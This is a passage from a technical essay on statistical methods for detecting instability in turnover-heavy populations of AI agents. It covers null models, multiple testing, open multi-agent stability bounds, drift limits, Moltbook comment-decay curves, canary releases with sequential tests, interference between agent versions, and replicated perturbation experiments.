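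The better null, which includes variation from ordinary turnover, makes real instability harder to detect. Suppose sampling error gives the change in AC1 between two windows a standard deviation of 0.04. A test at the 5% level then has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.10. If ordinary turnover adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.08, the chance drops to about 30%. Using logged dates and agent identities to explain part of the variation can recover some of this loss.

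The null also depends on how well past records describe normal turnover. An analyst with only three earlier updates can't say much about how large the next one might be. The analyst can check the null by running the whole test on past periods in which nothing went wrong. If the test raises alarms in far more than 5% of them, the null is leaving out something that happens regularly.

### Monitoring many populations at once

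Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 communities of agents and none is approaching a tipping point. Testing each at the 5% level gives about 50 false alarms per round. If instead 20 of the communities are losing stability and the test detects 80% of such cases, the operator gets 16 correct alarms and about 49 false ones.

Large environmental surveys face the same problem. *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts* generated 1,000 surrogates for each map cell and used a 10% threshold, so it would flag about a tenth of stable cells by chance. Rocha reported symptoms of resilience loss on up to 29% of the world's land area. The study used five indicators and marked the top and bottom 5% of places on each. This rule marks 10% of places per indicator even if every ecosystem is stable, and if the indicators were independent, it would mark about 41% of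 places on at least one. The map can show which places changed most relative to others, but the 29% doesn't measure how much land is losing resilience.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 communities, each p-value would have to be 0.005% or less, which requires at least 19,999 surrogates per community. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags every community up to that rank. If the 20th smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.1% and no later one qualifies, the operator investigates those 20 communities and expects at most about one false alarm among them.

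False alarms often come in groups. If all 1,000 communities use the same model, one update could set off hundreds of alarms in a single round, while other rounds have almost none. A community that gives a false alarm one week will also probably give another the next, because with a 100-day window and weekly tests, successive windows share 93 days of data.

An operator can instead test whether the total number of alarms is unusually high. Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, did this for 17 abrupt climate changes during and at the end of the last ice age. He used phase-randomised surrogates to test for a rise before each change, then ran the same test on 10,000 sets of 17 random dates to see how many rises occur by chance. Variance rose significantly before 12 of the real changes, and 9 were needed to exceed chance at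 the 95% level. Variance and AC1 rose together before 6 changes, and the threshold was 5.

If each random date had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 17 dates would produce three or more alarms only about 5% of the time. The threshold was much higher, at 9, which suggests that ordinary stretches of the ice core often contained trends that stationary surrogates rarely produced. Warm and cold periods differed in variance, which probably explains part of this. The result also depended on what Boers measured. Dust in the same ice core was strongly correlated with the oxygen record he had used, but its variance rose significantly before only two of the changes.

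When communities of agents share a model, the simulated null should give them all the same updates on the same dates. The operator can compare the number of alarms in each round with the number in the simulations. If a typical update causes 200 alarms in the simulations, 210 alarms would be unusual in a week without an update but not after a real one.

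## What can stay constant when the members change

A null model that includes turnover needs a description of normal behaviour, which so far has come from the population's own past. If agents and model versions never stop changing, there may be no past period that the present should resemble. In that case, whether a baseline exists depends on what the analyst expects to stay constant.

### State, distribution and rule

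The simplest baseline is a fixed state, such as 1,000 messages a day, to which the population returns after a disturbance. The equilibrium μ in the linear recovery model is one example.

A fixed distribution is a weaker requirement than a fixed count. The daily message count may never settle, but the share of days with more than 1,200 messages stays the same. A fixed rule is weaker still, because only the way the population moves from one state to the next, including how agents arrive and leave, has to stay the same. Suppose nobody joins a community and each agent has a 2% chance of leaving every week. The community halves in about 34 weeks, so its message counts have no fixed average or distribution, but the rule never changes.

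| Baseline | What stays the same | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | The average level | Stronger noise or slower recovery around that level |
| Fixed distribution | How often each level occurs | Slower recovery combined with weaker noise |
| Fixed rule | How each state leads to the next | Different behaviour in states the population hasn't visited |

The middle row follows from the variance formula, σ²/(2λ). If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per day while σ² falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance stays at 1. A histogram of daily counts would look the same before and after, even though the recovery time grew from 2 to 10 days.

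### Stability without convergence

In control engineering, an open multi-agent system is one whose agents keep joining and leaving. Engineers usually judge a group of agents by whether it converges, meaning that its values get ever closer to a single point. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Martin, 2017) explains that an open system can't converge because every arrival disturbs it again. Even a population that absorbs each newcomer within minutes would therefore fail a convergence test. Treating the membership as fixed also becomes harder to justify as a population grows, because departures become more frequent. If 1,000 agents stay for 100 days on average, one leaves about every 2.4 hours.

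*Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (Franceschelli and Frasca, 2019) defines stability as staying near a moving target rather than converging. The target at each step is the equilibrium the agents would reach if the membership, connections and inputs stopped changing then. Distance from the target is a root mean square over the agents present, so populations of different sizes can be compared. The system is "open stable" with radius R if, for any distance greater than R, a population that starts close enough to the target always stays within that distance of it.

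Their theorem gives four conditions that together guarantee this:

1. With the membership frozen, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most γ, which is less than 1. This property is called contraction.
2. The target moves by at most B per step.
3. Newcomers add at most H to the distance per step.
4. The number of agents after each step is at least β² times the number before it, and β is greater than γ.

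The radius is then

R = (B + H)/(1 − γ/β)

For a single quantity in a population that doesn't shrink, β is 1. If γ is 0.9 and the shocks B + H total at most 0.5 per step, R is 0.5/0.1 = 5. At a distance of 5, contraction removes 0.5 per step, which is the most the shocks can add.

If a shock arrives only every ten steps, the distance shrinks between shocks to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its value. The largest distance D just after a shock satisfies D = 0.35D + 0.5, so D is about 0.77. The table gives this limit for other intervals, assuming the population starts at its equilibrium.

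| Steps between shocks | Largest distance just after a shock |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.57 |

More frequent arrivals can therefore endanger a population even if its recovery rate hasn't changed. If the valley's rim is 4 units from the bottom, shocks every ten steps can't push the population over it, but shocks at every step could.

These limits are cautious because they assume that every shock pushes in the same direction. Suppose 1% of the agents are new at each step and each newcomer starts 3 units from its target, so H = √0.01 × 3 = 0.3. If the target stays still, the theorem's limit on the distance is 3. But if each agent closes a tenth of its gap per step and departures are random, the root-mean-square distance settles at about 0.67.

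One large model update can make the guarantee useless. The theorem uses the farthest the target moves in any single step, so an update that moves the target by 3 units raises R to 33, even if the population absorbs the update within a few dozen steps.

Departures matter because the agents that leave may be the ones closest to their targets. If 19% of the population leaves this way, the root-mean-square distance of the remaining agents can rise by a factor of up to 1/0.9. An increase that large cancels a full step of contraction at γ = 0.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a population that can shrink that fast.

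The contraction condition also rules out tipping points. If every step brings any two states closer together, there can be only one equilibrium and no other state to tip into. In a population with a tipping point, the condition can hold at best within one basin, the set of states that return to the same equilibrium. The radius is then a valid limit only if it is smaller than the distance to the basin's edge, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

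Franceschelli and Frasca apply the theorem to devices on a power grid that estimate their average consumption while other devices log in and out. At each step, a device moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates and a share α of the way towards its own planned consumption. Here γ is 1 − α. A larger α speeds up recovery but makes the estimates less accurate, because it keeps each one closer to the device's own consumption.

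### Disagreement and the average under constant replacement

The stability radius limits how far a population can stray but doesn't describe where it usually is. Hendrickx and Martin calculated this typical position for gossip, the random pairwise averaging described earlier. At each event, with probability p, a newcomer replaces a random agent; otherwise, two agents meet and average their values. Newcomers' values have mean zero and variance σ².

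Let V be the variance across the n agents, a measure of how much they disagree. A meeting reduces V by V/n on average. In a large population, a replacement removes about V/n and adds about σ²/n. The expected change per event is therefore

[p(σ² − V) − (1 − p)V]/n = (pσ² − V)/n

This is zero when V = pσ². With nine meetings for each replacement, disagreement settles at a tenth of the newcomers' variance, as reported earlier. It can stay at that level even if every agent is eventually replaced.

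The same equation gives the rate at which disagreement returns to equilibrium. Each event closes 1/n of the gap, so in a population of 1,000 the gap shrinks to 37% of its original size after 1,000 events. If an outside event raised V from its equilibrium of 0.1 to 0.5, V would fall back to about 0.25 over those 1,000 events. A rolling window can in principle measure both the equilibrium and the recovery rate, even if the window is longer than the turnover time. This works only if newcomers keep coming from the same distribution and agents keep interacting in the same way.

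The population's average is a poor measure to use in such a window. Meetings leave it unchanged, so it returns to zero only as newcomers replace old agents. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 agents, its recovery time is 10,000 events, ten times that of disagreement. If an analyst observes the average once every 1,000 events, its AC1 is about 0.90. Halving the rate of replacement raises this to 0.95 only because agents stay longer, but the rise looks like critical slowing down.

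Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues call quantities like disagreement that don't grow with the population "descriptors". They show that the expected values of two descriptors, the square of the average and the average of the squares, follow a pair of linear equations however many agents there are. When arrivals and departures happen separately, so that the population size varies, they obtain an upper limit on disagreement instead of an exact value. Both results assume that every agent is equally likely to leave, an assumption that would fail if unstable agents left first.

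### Half-life and outdated information

In peer-to-peer networks, computers share data without a central server and may disconnect at any time, so turnover is constant. *Analysis of the Evolution of Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Liben-Nowell, Balakrishnan and Karger, 2002) measures this turnover with a half-life. From any starting time, the doubling time is how long it takes for as many new computers to arrive as were present at the start. The halving time is how long it takes for half of those originally present to leave. The half-life is the shorter of the two.

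If 1,000 agents stay for an average of ten days and leave at random, the halving time is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 days. In a steady state, 100 agents arrive each day, so the doubling time is ten days. The half-life is the shorter of the two, 6.9 days. If arrivals jump to 500 a day, the doubling time drops to two days and so does the half-life, although agents are not leaving any sooner. The turnover time used elsewhere is different because it is based on activity instead of members.

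Liben-Nowell and colleagues define a whole system's half-life as the shortest half-life at any point in its history. For a site like Moltbook, the launch rush would probably set that figure permanently, so the current half-life is more useful for monitoring.

Half-life determines how often records need updating. Under an unfavourable sequence of arrivals and departures, a computer that is notified of fewer than k others per half-life loses all its contacts with a probability of at least 0.418ᵏ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for k = 8 and about 1 in a million for k = 16. The number of notifications per half-life therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. If the half-life shrinks from a week to a day, each computer needs notifications seven times as often.

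Outdated records also limit how well anyone can know the current average. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent a fixed value and let a newcomer with a new value replace it at a random time. The longer ago someone observed an agent, the more likely it is that the agent has since left. Let ρ be the average number of times an agent learns every current value during its stay. In a population of N agents that has been running for a long time, no method can achieve a mean squared error below

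σ² · (N − 1)/N² · 1/(1 + ρ/2)

For ten agents with σ = 1, the typical error is at least 0.30 without any updates, 0.21 with two updates per stay, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with 100. These lower bounds hold even if the agents have unlimited memory and know the replacement rate. Similarly, an operator who surveys a population at random times can reduce the error by surveying more often but can never remove it.

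In a population of 1,000, the limit is only 0.03 even without updates, because the agents know the distribution of newcomers' values and so can accurately guess the average of a large group. After an unannounced model update, they would no longer know that distribution.

### Error that no window removes

If the distribution itself keeps drifting, an analyst can never know it exactly. Learning theorists have worked out how much error remains for a learner that has to choose a yes-or-no rule, such as "flag any hour with more than a certain number of messages". Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarize the central theorem. It makes three assumptions:

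- The observations are independent, with one from each successive distribution.
- From one distribution to the next, the probability of any event changes by at most Δ.
- The family of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, ν. This is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for rules with a single cutoff.

The gap between a learner's expected error and that of the best rule in the family can then be kept to order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no learner can guarantee a gap of smaller order.

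The cube root comes from the choice of window. Learning from the last r observations gives a sampling error of about √(ν/r) and a drift error of about rΔ. Suppose ν is 1 and the distribution moves by at most one part in a million per observation. Leaving out constant factors, a window of 1,000 gives a total error of 3.3%, a window of 10,000 gives 2%, and a window of 100,000 gives 10%. The best window for estimating λ, derived earlier, balances the same two errors.

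The limit applies to any method of analysis, as the example of a coin shows. Suppose the coin's chance of heads can change by one part in a million per toss. Over 10,000 tosses, it could change by one percentage point, and the chance error in the share of heads would be half a point. A smaller change, or one over fewer tosses, would be hard to distinguish from luck. An analyst therefore can't rule out a recent shift of around one percentage point, however they use the older tosses.

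Greater accuracy requires much slower drift. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long) finds that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule only if the drift per observation is at most of order ε³/ν, so halving ε requires drift to be eight times slower. The problem is easier when the inputs keep the same distribution and only the correct answers change. For that case, *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) finds that the tolerable drift for two common families of rules is of order ε²/ν, even with unlimited computing power.

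Mazzetto and Upfal's own method works without knowledge of the drift rate. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the longer window's results differ from the shorter one's by more than about four times the expected sampling error. Its error is at most a constant factor times the error guaranteed for the best window chosen with knowledge of the drift. The constant is large in their proof, so the guarantee could be loose for short records.

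Independence is the most doubtful assumption for agent populations, because successive observations of one population are autocorrelated. Independent communities that drift together would provide better data. Eight times as many communities would provide eight times as many observations in the same period, which would cut the drift per observation to an eighth and halve the error.

The limit also covers the worst case, in which the distribution may drift in any direction. If a fixed rule drives the changes and the analyst knows its form, the whole record can be used to estimate the same few numbers. In the gossip model, for example, the replacement rate p stays the same however much the agents' values move, so the error in the estimate of p keeps shrinking as the record grows. A fast-changing population may therefore have a usable baseline if some feature of its rule stays constant.

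### A stable curve on Moltbook

Moltbook provides evidence that some things can stay constant when the members change. De Marzo and colleagues took the posts created on the 15th of each month from February to August 2026 and followed each for 30 days. They measured how long each post kept receiving comments and how quickly the comments slowed.

The curves for the seven cohorts nearly coincided, despite the more than tenfold fall in weekly active agents described earlier. Some of that fall may predate the first cohort, because activity peaked during the launch. But the redesigned checklist that halved daily posting arrived between the first two cohort dates, and the curve stayed much the same. Most posts stopped receiving comments within hours, and a few kept receiving them for days. The percentage growth in comments per half hour fell roughly as the post's age to the power −1.23, so at ten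 hours it was about 6% of its value at one hour.

A pattern like this can serve as a baseline because it describes what happens to a typical post, whatever the number of posts or agents. Each month provides a new sample to compare with it. Among the longest-lasting posts, the number with a given duration is proportional to that duration to the power −1.35. If this were true all the way to the 30-day limit, about 20% of the posts that stayed active for at least a day would stay active for at least ten. In a month with 1,000 such posts, chance would typically move that share by about 1.3 percentage points. A share of 25% would suggest that something in the agents, the site or the data collection had changed.

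The comparison leaves out posts with 100 or more comments, which are only 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of all comments. It also excludes posts flooded by spam. A change confined to the busiest discussions would therefore not appear in the curve.

Other patterns did not last. Comments per post followed a power law during the launch, but a lognormal curve fitted them better over the longer period. The distribution of discussion depths had one peak during the launch and two over the longer period. Either launch pattern would have failed as a baseline as the site matured. Choosing only the patterns that lasted carries the opposite risk of favouring measures that respond to very little.

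The decay curve may stay constant when the members change. De Marzo and colleagues note that it resembles the pattern earlier research found among people on Twitter. If the curve arises mainly because new posts displace old ones, it might look the same whether agents ignore one another or copy one another closely. It could then fail to reveal instability, since more copying was enough to make the population unstable in the earlier example of cautious and imitative agents.

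Even a perfect description of the rule near equilibrium could not show how far the system can move before it stops returning there. The earlier checks for model updates have the same limit. On Moltbook, the largest recorded change was the loss of more than nine tenths of the weekly active agents, and it barely altered the curve. The record therefore contains no case in which the curve gave advance warning of a major change.

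## Simultaneous controls and deliberate tests in place of a historical baseline

When a population has no stable past, an analyst can compare it with a similar population observed at the same time. Software companies do this when they release a new version, running it alongside the old one and looking for differences. Unlike a before-and-after regression, this separates the effect of the release from anything else that happened that day. It works only if the two groups don't affect each other, which is doubtful for agents that interact.

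### How canary analysis works

Engineers call the method canarying, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as releasing a change to part of a service, the canary, for a limited time and evaluating the result. If a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail while engineers find the fault.

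The control is usually a small group of new servers running the old version. Netflix's slides from QCon New York (2015) show 88 existing servers, 6 control servers and 6 canary servers, which run the new version. The control servers have to be new because a server that has just started differs from one that has run for weeks; for example, its cache of recently used data is still empty. If engineers compared the canary with the 88 old servers, they could mistake a start-up effect for a fault in the new version. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, therefore recommends that both groups start at the same time, be the same size and receive the same type and amount of traffic.

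The control has to be simultaneous because demand changes constantly. Google warns that comparing activity before and after a Monday release might mean comparing a weekend with a business day. If each group's hourly activity has a variance of 1, and outside events affecting both groups produce a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the groups has a variance of 0.2. The difference between two unrelated periods would have a variance of 2.

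AI agents also have a start-up effect, because their memories fill up as they run. New-version agents with empty memories need a control group whose memories are also empty. But this comparison doesn't show how the new version will behave after weeks of experience. Giving both groups copies of the same existing memories would reduce this problem.

Netflix and Google automated the comparison in Kayenta, a free tool whose release SiliconANGLE (2018) reported in April of that year. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe sending about 1% of traffic to the canary and typically using three servers for each group. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the default procedure:

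1. Kayenta collects the chosen metrics, such as error rates and response times, from both groups.
2. It handles missing values and, if the operator wishes, removes extreme ones.
3. For each metric, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of values by their ranks, to calculate a 98% confidence interval for the difference. It flags the metric only if the whole interval lies further from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference. Operators can also set a minimum size of change.
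4. It scores each group of metrics by the percentage that pass, then takes a weighted average of the groups.
5. It compares the final score with thresholds chosen by the operator. A high score lets the release continue, a middling one can send the decision to a person, and a low one restores the old version.

Suppose error metrics carry 60% of the weight and activity metrics carry 40%. If all the error metrics and three of the four activity metrics pass, the score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 90. Spinnaker suggests three one-hour runs, stopping if any run scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 in the last. A score of 90 would pass in either of the first two runs but fail in the last. An operator can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it reduces the score to zero.

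Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric in each run. For values that roughly follow a bell curve, the rule in step 3 flags a difference once it reaches about 3.1 standard errors. That is close to the threshold in the earlier comparison of two 50-observation stretches, so strong autocorrelation would cause false alarms about as often here.

The standard metrics can also miss a loss of stability, because an update that slows recovery may leave average activity unchanged. An operator could add a metric whose average depends on AC1, such as the product of forecast error and previous distance suggested for ADWIN. Detecting a halving of λ still takes about 63 recovery times, although both groups can now collect their data at once. A three-hour canary would therefore be long enough only if the population recovered from disturbances in less than three minutes.

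### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

Engineers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they tend to check the results repeatedly. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits false alarms to 5% only if they run it once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers often repeated Kayenta's tests during a canary. Its simulation ran 100 comparisons between identical groups and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann–Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 comparisons, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also standard, did so in 64. The paper's own sequential test raised none.

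The sequential test draws a curve for each group showing what share of its observations fall below each value. It surrounds each curve with a band that reflects uncertainty, and raises an alarm when the bands separate at any point. The bands have to be wide enough to remain valid however often anyone looks. After n observations, each extends above and below its curve by

0.85 × √[(ln(ln(en)) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

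Here e is about 2.718, and α is the chance that the true curve ever leaves the band. The table shows how far apart the two curves must be to trigger an alarm when the total false-alarm rate is 5%. The middle column uses similar bands designed for a single test.

| Observations in each group | One planned test | Continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 percentage points | 55 percentage points |
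| 1,000 | 9 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 3 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

Continuous checking takes about four times as much data to detect a given difference, but a large fault can trigger an alarm long before a planned test would have run. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. In another, the test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the existing method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

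Comparing whole distributions also reveals faults an average can hide, such as a few viewers waiting far longer than before. If no fault appears, the operator can stop the test once any remaining difference must be below a chosen tolerance. With 10,000 observations in each group and an observed gap of one percentage point, the true gap is at most about 7 points. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that adjusting for other measured differences between users can shorten such tests further.

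These guarantees assume independent observations, which is more reasonable for viewers in separate homes than for agents replying to one another. For counts of events, the test also assumes that the times between events keep the same distribution. Lindon and colleagues expect a long canary to break that assumption as usage changes during the day, and they don't know how much this would weaken the guarantee.

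Operators already use canaries for language-model agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to each new agent version while monitoring errors, customer satisfaction and how often a person has to take over. For agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes forbidding changes during the canary, or treating each changed version as a new candidate. Otherwise, the agent that passes may differ from the one the operator began testing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that there has been little formal study of model canaries when the data are drifting.

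### When the canary and the control affect each other

A new version can change the behaviour of agents still running the old one, which statisticians call interference. This can happen on a site like Moltbook, where agents read the same posts, or in a market, where they compete for the same buyers. It is less likely among customer-support agents, which mostly deal with separate customers.

Suppose the number of messages an agent sends each day equals its own base rate plus half of the population's average. A new version raises the base rate by 10. In a canary of any size, new-version agents send 10 more messages than the control agents. But once every agent has the new version, each sends 20 more than before, because it also reacts to the increase in everyone else's messages. In general, if agents add a share c of the average, the full effect is

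full effect = measured difference / (1 − c)

At c = 0.9, the full effect is 100, ten times what the canary shows. If agents adjust step by step, the population becomes unstable when c reaches 1, so the canary understates the effect most when the population is closest to instability. If agents compete, sending fewer messages when others send more, the canary overstates the effect. At c = −0.5, for example, the full effect is 6.7, but the canary shows 10.

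A small canary can also fail to show that a new version is destabilizing. In the earlier example of cautious and imitative agents, a 5% share of imitators raises the AC1 of the population average from 0.50 to 0.535. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 9,400 observations on each side, or more than a year of hourly data. Yet the population would stop recovering if the imitators' share reached about 71%. Google recommends checking absolute measures of a service's health as well, because a bad canary can make the control deteriorate too.

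Interference is large in some real markets. Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, studied a change to seller fees on Airbnb. They assigned the change to individual listings in one experiment and to clusters of similar listings in another. By comparing the two, they estimated that interference accounted for 32.60% of the effect measured with individual assignment. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) reports that in other studies and simulations the bias ranged from a third of the true effect to as large as the effect itself.

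No published study appears to have measured interference between treated and control language-model agents. The closest evidence concerns whether identical agents stay comparable after they interact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created groups of eight copies of one Qwen model and gave each copy a private brief about dividing a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds. Before and after, every agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget.

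Agents that talked changed their answers by about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than agents with the same briefs that had not talked. The result was similar for two budget problems (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). However, agents that wrote a similar amount alone also changed by about 0.7 points more than that comparison group. The difference between talking and writing alone could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39), so the evidence that contact with other agents caused the change is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

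Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. This is a sensible precaution, although an average change doesn't measure how similar a group's members are. If m agents share a group and the correlation between any two is r, they provide as much information about an average as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 agents provide as much information as about 91 independent ones.

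### Clusters, alternating periods and replicas

An operator can reduce interference by assigning each community entirely to one version. The number of communities then matters more than the number of agents. If three communities run each version, the smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can produce is 10%, however large the difference. With four communities per version, it is 2.9%. Messages between communities will still bias the result.

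Separating agents may also change their behaviour. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents running on four different models repeatedly choose a label and try to match their partners. The population ended in full agreement in 21 of 189 runs when similar agents were paired, in 31 when the same agents had random partners, and in 78 when the same number of meetings was also spread across all ten agents. A control community that lost its usual contacts might therefore stop resembling the population it came from.

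The operator can avoid dividing the population by switching everyone to the new version for a period, then back, and repeating. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) cites Lyft and DoorDash as users of this method, but says it is not feasible when a change significantly alters the interface people see. Switching everyone also exposes the whole population to any fault.

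When an operator alternates between two versions, the effects of one period must fade before the next measurement. With a recovery time of 10 hours, about 5% of a disturbance remains after 30 hours. Discarding the first 30 hours of each 48-hour period leaves only 18 hours of data. Agents may also remember what happened under the other version, and a population that has tipped into a different state may not return when the operator switches back.

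Replicated test populations avoid both problems because each copy is a separate world. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 simulated hours each, to find which features of its social network were reproducible. It tested complete saved copies of the agents outside the world so the tests could not influence events inside it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran 30 simulations of a technology forum, each covering 30 days, to separate consistent patterns from chance.

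Operators can also use replicas to test different shares of a new version. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared markets where all five sellers ran on one model with markets where three ran on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator could similarly run replicas with the new version at 5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of agents, which matters because thresholds vary by model.

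The market crash simulations in *CrashGym* (2026) suggest two further precautions. Each experiment runs a pair of markets from the same random seed, one with an intervention and one without, and repeats this eight times. Another experiment compares the control with itself, which should show no effect.

| Design | Bias that can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | Contact between clusters; changes caused by separation | Few independent observations |
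| Alternating periods | Memories and effects left over from the previous period | Discarded data; the whole population is exposed |
| Replicated test populations | Differences from the live population | Running every agent in every copy |

Test populations lack the real users, money and outside events that affect a live one. Small live pilots are more realistic but can still mislead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people often supervise pilots more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

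### Measuring stability across parallel populations

Instead of following one population for hundreds of steps, an analyst can measure many parallel populations at two neighbouring moments. If the populations all follow the linear recovery model with the same λ, the correlation between the two sets of values is AC1. The earlier formula gives its standard error, with the number of independent populations in place of the number of observations, so 200 populations with an AC1 of 0.80 give a standard error of about 0.04.

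When populations are compared with each other at the same time, no measurement window has to span a model update, and the analyst can remove a trend shared by every population by subtracting the average across populations at each moment. But reliably distinguishing an AC1 of 0.80 from one of 0.90 takes about 430 populations of each kind, the same as the number of observations needed on each side of an update in a single record.

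The populations must also be alike. If their equilibria differ, each population tends to stay higher or lower than the others at both measurements, which raises the correlation. Suppose the fluctuations have a variance of 1 and a true AC1 of 0.50. If the equilibria also have a variance of 1 across populations, the measured AC1 rises to 0.75, as it did earlier with a step in the mean. A third measurement removes this bias because the analyst can then use the earlier formula based on changes, φ = 1 + 2r.

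Biologists have observed slowing down directly in replicated populations. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew many laboratory populations of yeast under different conditions. Near the point of collapse, population density fluctuated more widely and the fluctuations lasted longer.

### Disturbing a population and timing its recovery

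An analyst can also disturb a population slightly and time its recovery. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) did this with cyanobacteria in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*. Too much light inhibits the bacteria's growth, and above a critical level the population collapses. As the light approached that level, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances.

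Whole-lake experiments are harder to replicate, but they can have a simultaneous control. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake as the control. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. These signals came from natural fluctuations rather than from timing the lake's recovery after a disturbance.

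In the linear recovery model, a disturbance of A standard deviations provides as much information about λ as observing the undisturbed population for A²/2 recovery times. A disturbance of two standard deviations is equivalent to two recovery times of observation, and one of four is equivalent to eight. A small, safe disturbance to a single population reveals little, but an operator can repeat it on many copies at once. Disturbing 20 copies by three standard deviations each gives as much information as 90 recovery times of observation. After roughly three recovery times, the typical error in λ would be about 15%, assuming the equilibrium is known.

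How recovery rate relates to distance from a tipping point depends on the kind of tipping point. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the distance near a fold bifurcation, and to the distance itself near several other kinds of bifurcation. If λ halves, a system approaching a fold has a quarter of its earlier distance left, while a system approaching one of the other kinds has half.

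The recovery must also finish before turnover changes the population:

3/λ ≪ turnover time

After three recovery times (3/λ), about 5% of the disturbance remains. If the turnover time is 50 days, newcomers account for about 4% of activity by that point when the recovery time is one day, and about 34% when it is 10 days.

Turnover can also make recovery look faster than it is. If the disturbance is false information in the agents' memories and newcomers arrive without it, the disturbance fades at λ plus the replacement rate, which is 0.014 per day for a 50-day turnover time. When λ is 0.10 per day, recovery looks 14% faster than it is. When λ falls to 0.01, recovery looks more than twice as fast, so turnover hides the slowing down when detecting it matters most. An operator can prevent this in test copies by fixing their membership and model version.

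Repeated disturbances need enough time between them. *Resilience* (2026) points out that when recovery becomes very slow, a second disturbance can arrive before the system has recovered from the first. A series of tests that starts out safe could then become dangerous as the population weakens.

Small disturbances can't show how far the population can move before it stops returning. In *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data*, van Kan, Jegminat and Donges (2021) estimate this from large disturbances by counting how often a system returns to each possible state. In a simple model of the Amazon rainforest, they needed about 100 disturbances for a reliable estimate near a tipping point. In a model of the Atlantic circulation, they needed about 1,000 at each level of fresh water. The method also requires conditions to stay nearly constant across many disturbances. Its errors were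 largest near the tipping points because recovery was slow there.

An operator could not safely subject a live population to a disturbance large enough to risk tipping it, but could do so to copies. If 20 copies all recover from the same large disturbance, the chance that another copy would fail to recover is probably below 14%. This kind of test could detect an update that changes only how large a disturbance the population can recover from.

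Saab and Abdallah ran the closest published test on language-model agents. They continued populations of ten agents both with and without forcing one agent to deviate from the shared label. Recovery was typically immediate, and they report averages of 1.08 and 1.25 extra rounds of disagreement. But quick recovery did not guarantee lasting agreement across their experiments. With one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 18 runs in which agents remembered past rounds reached full agreement at some point, but only 6 ended in agreement.

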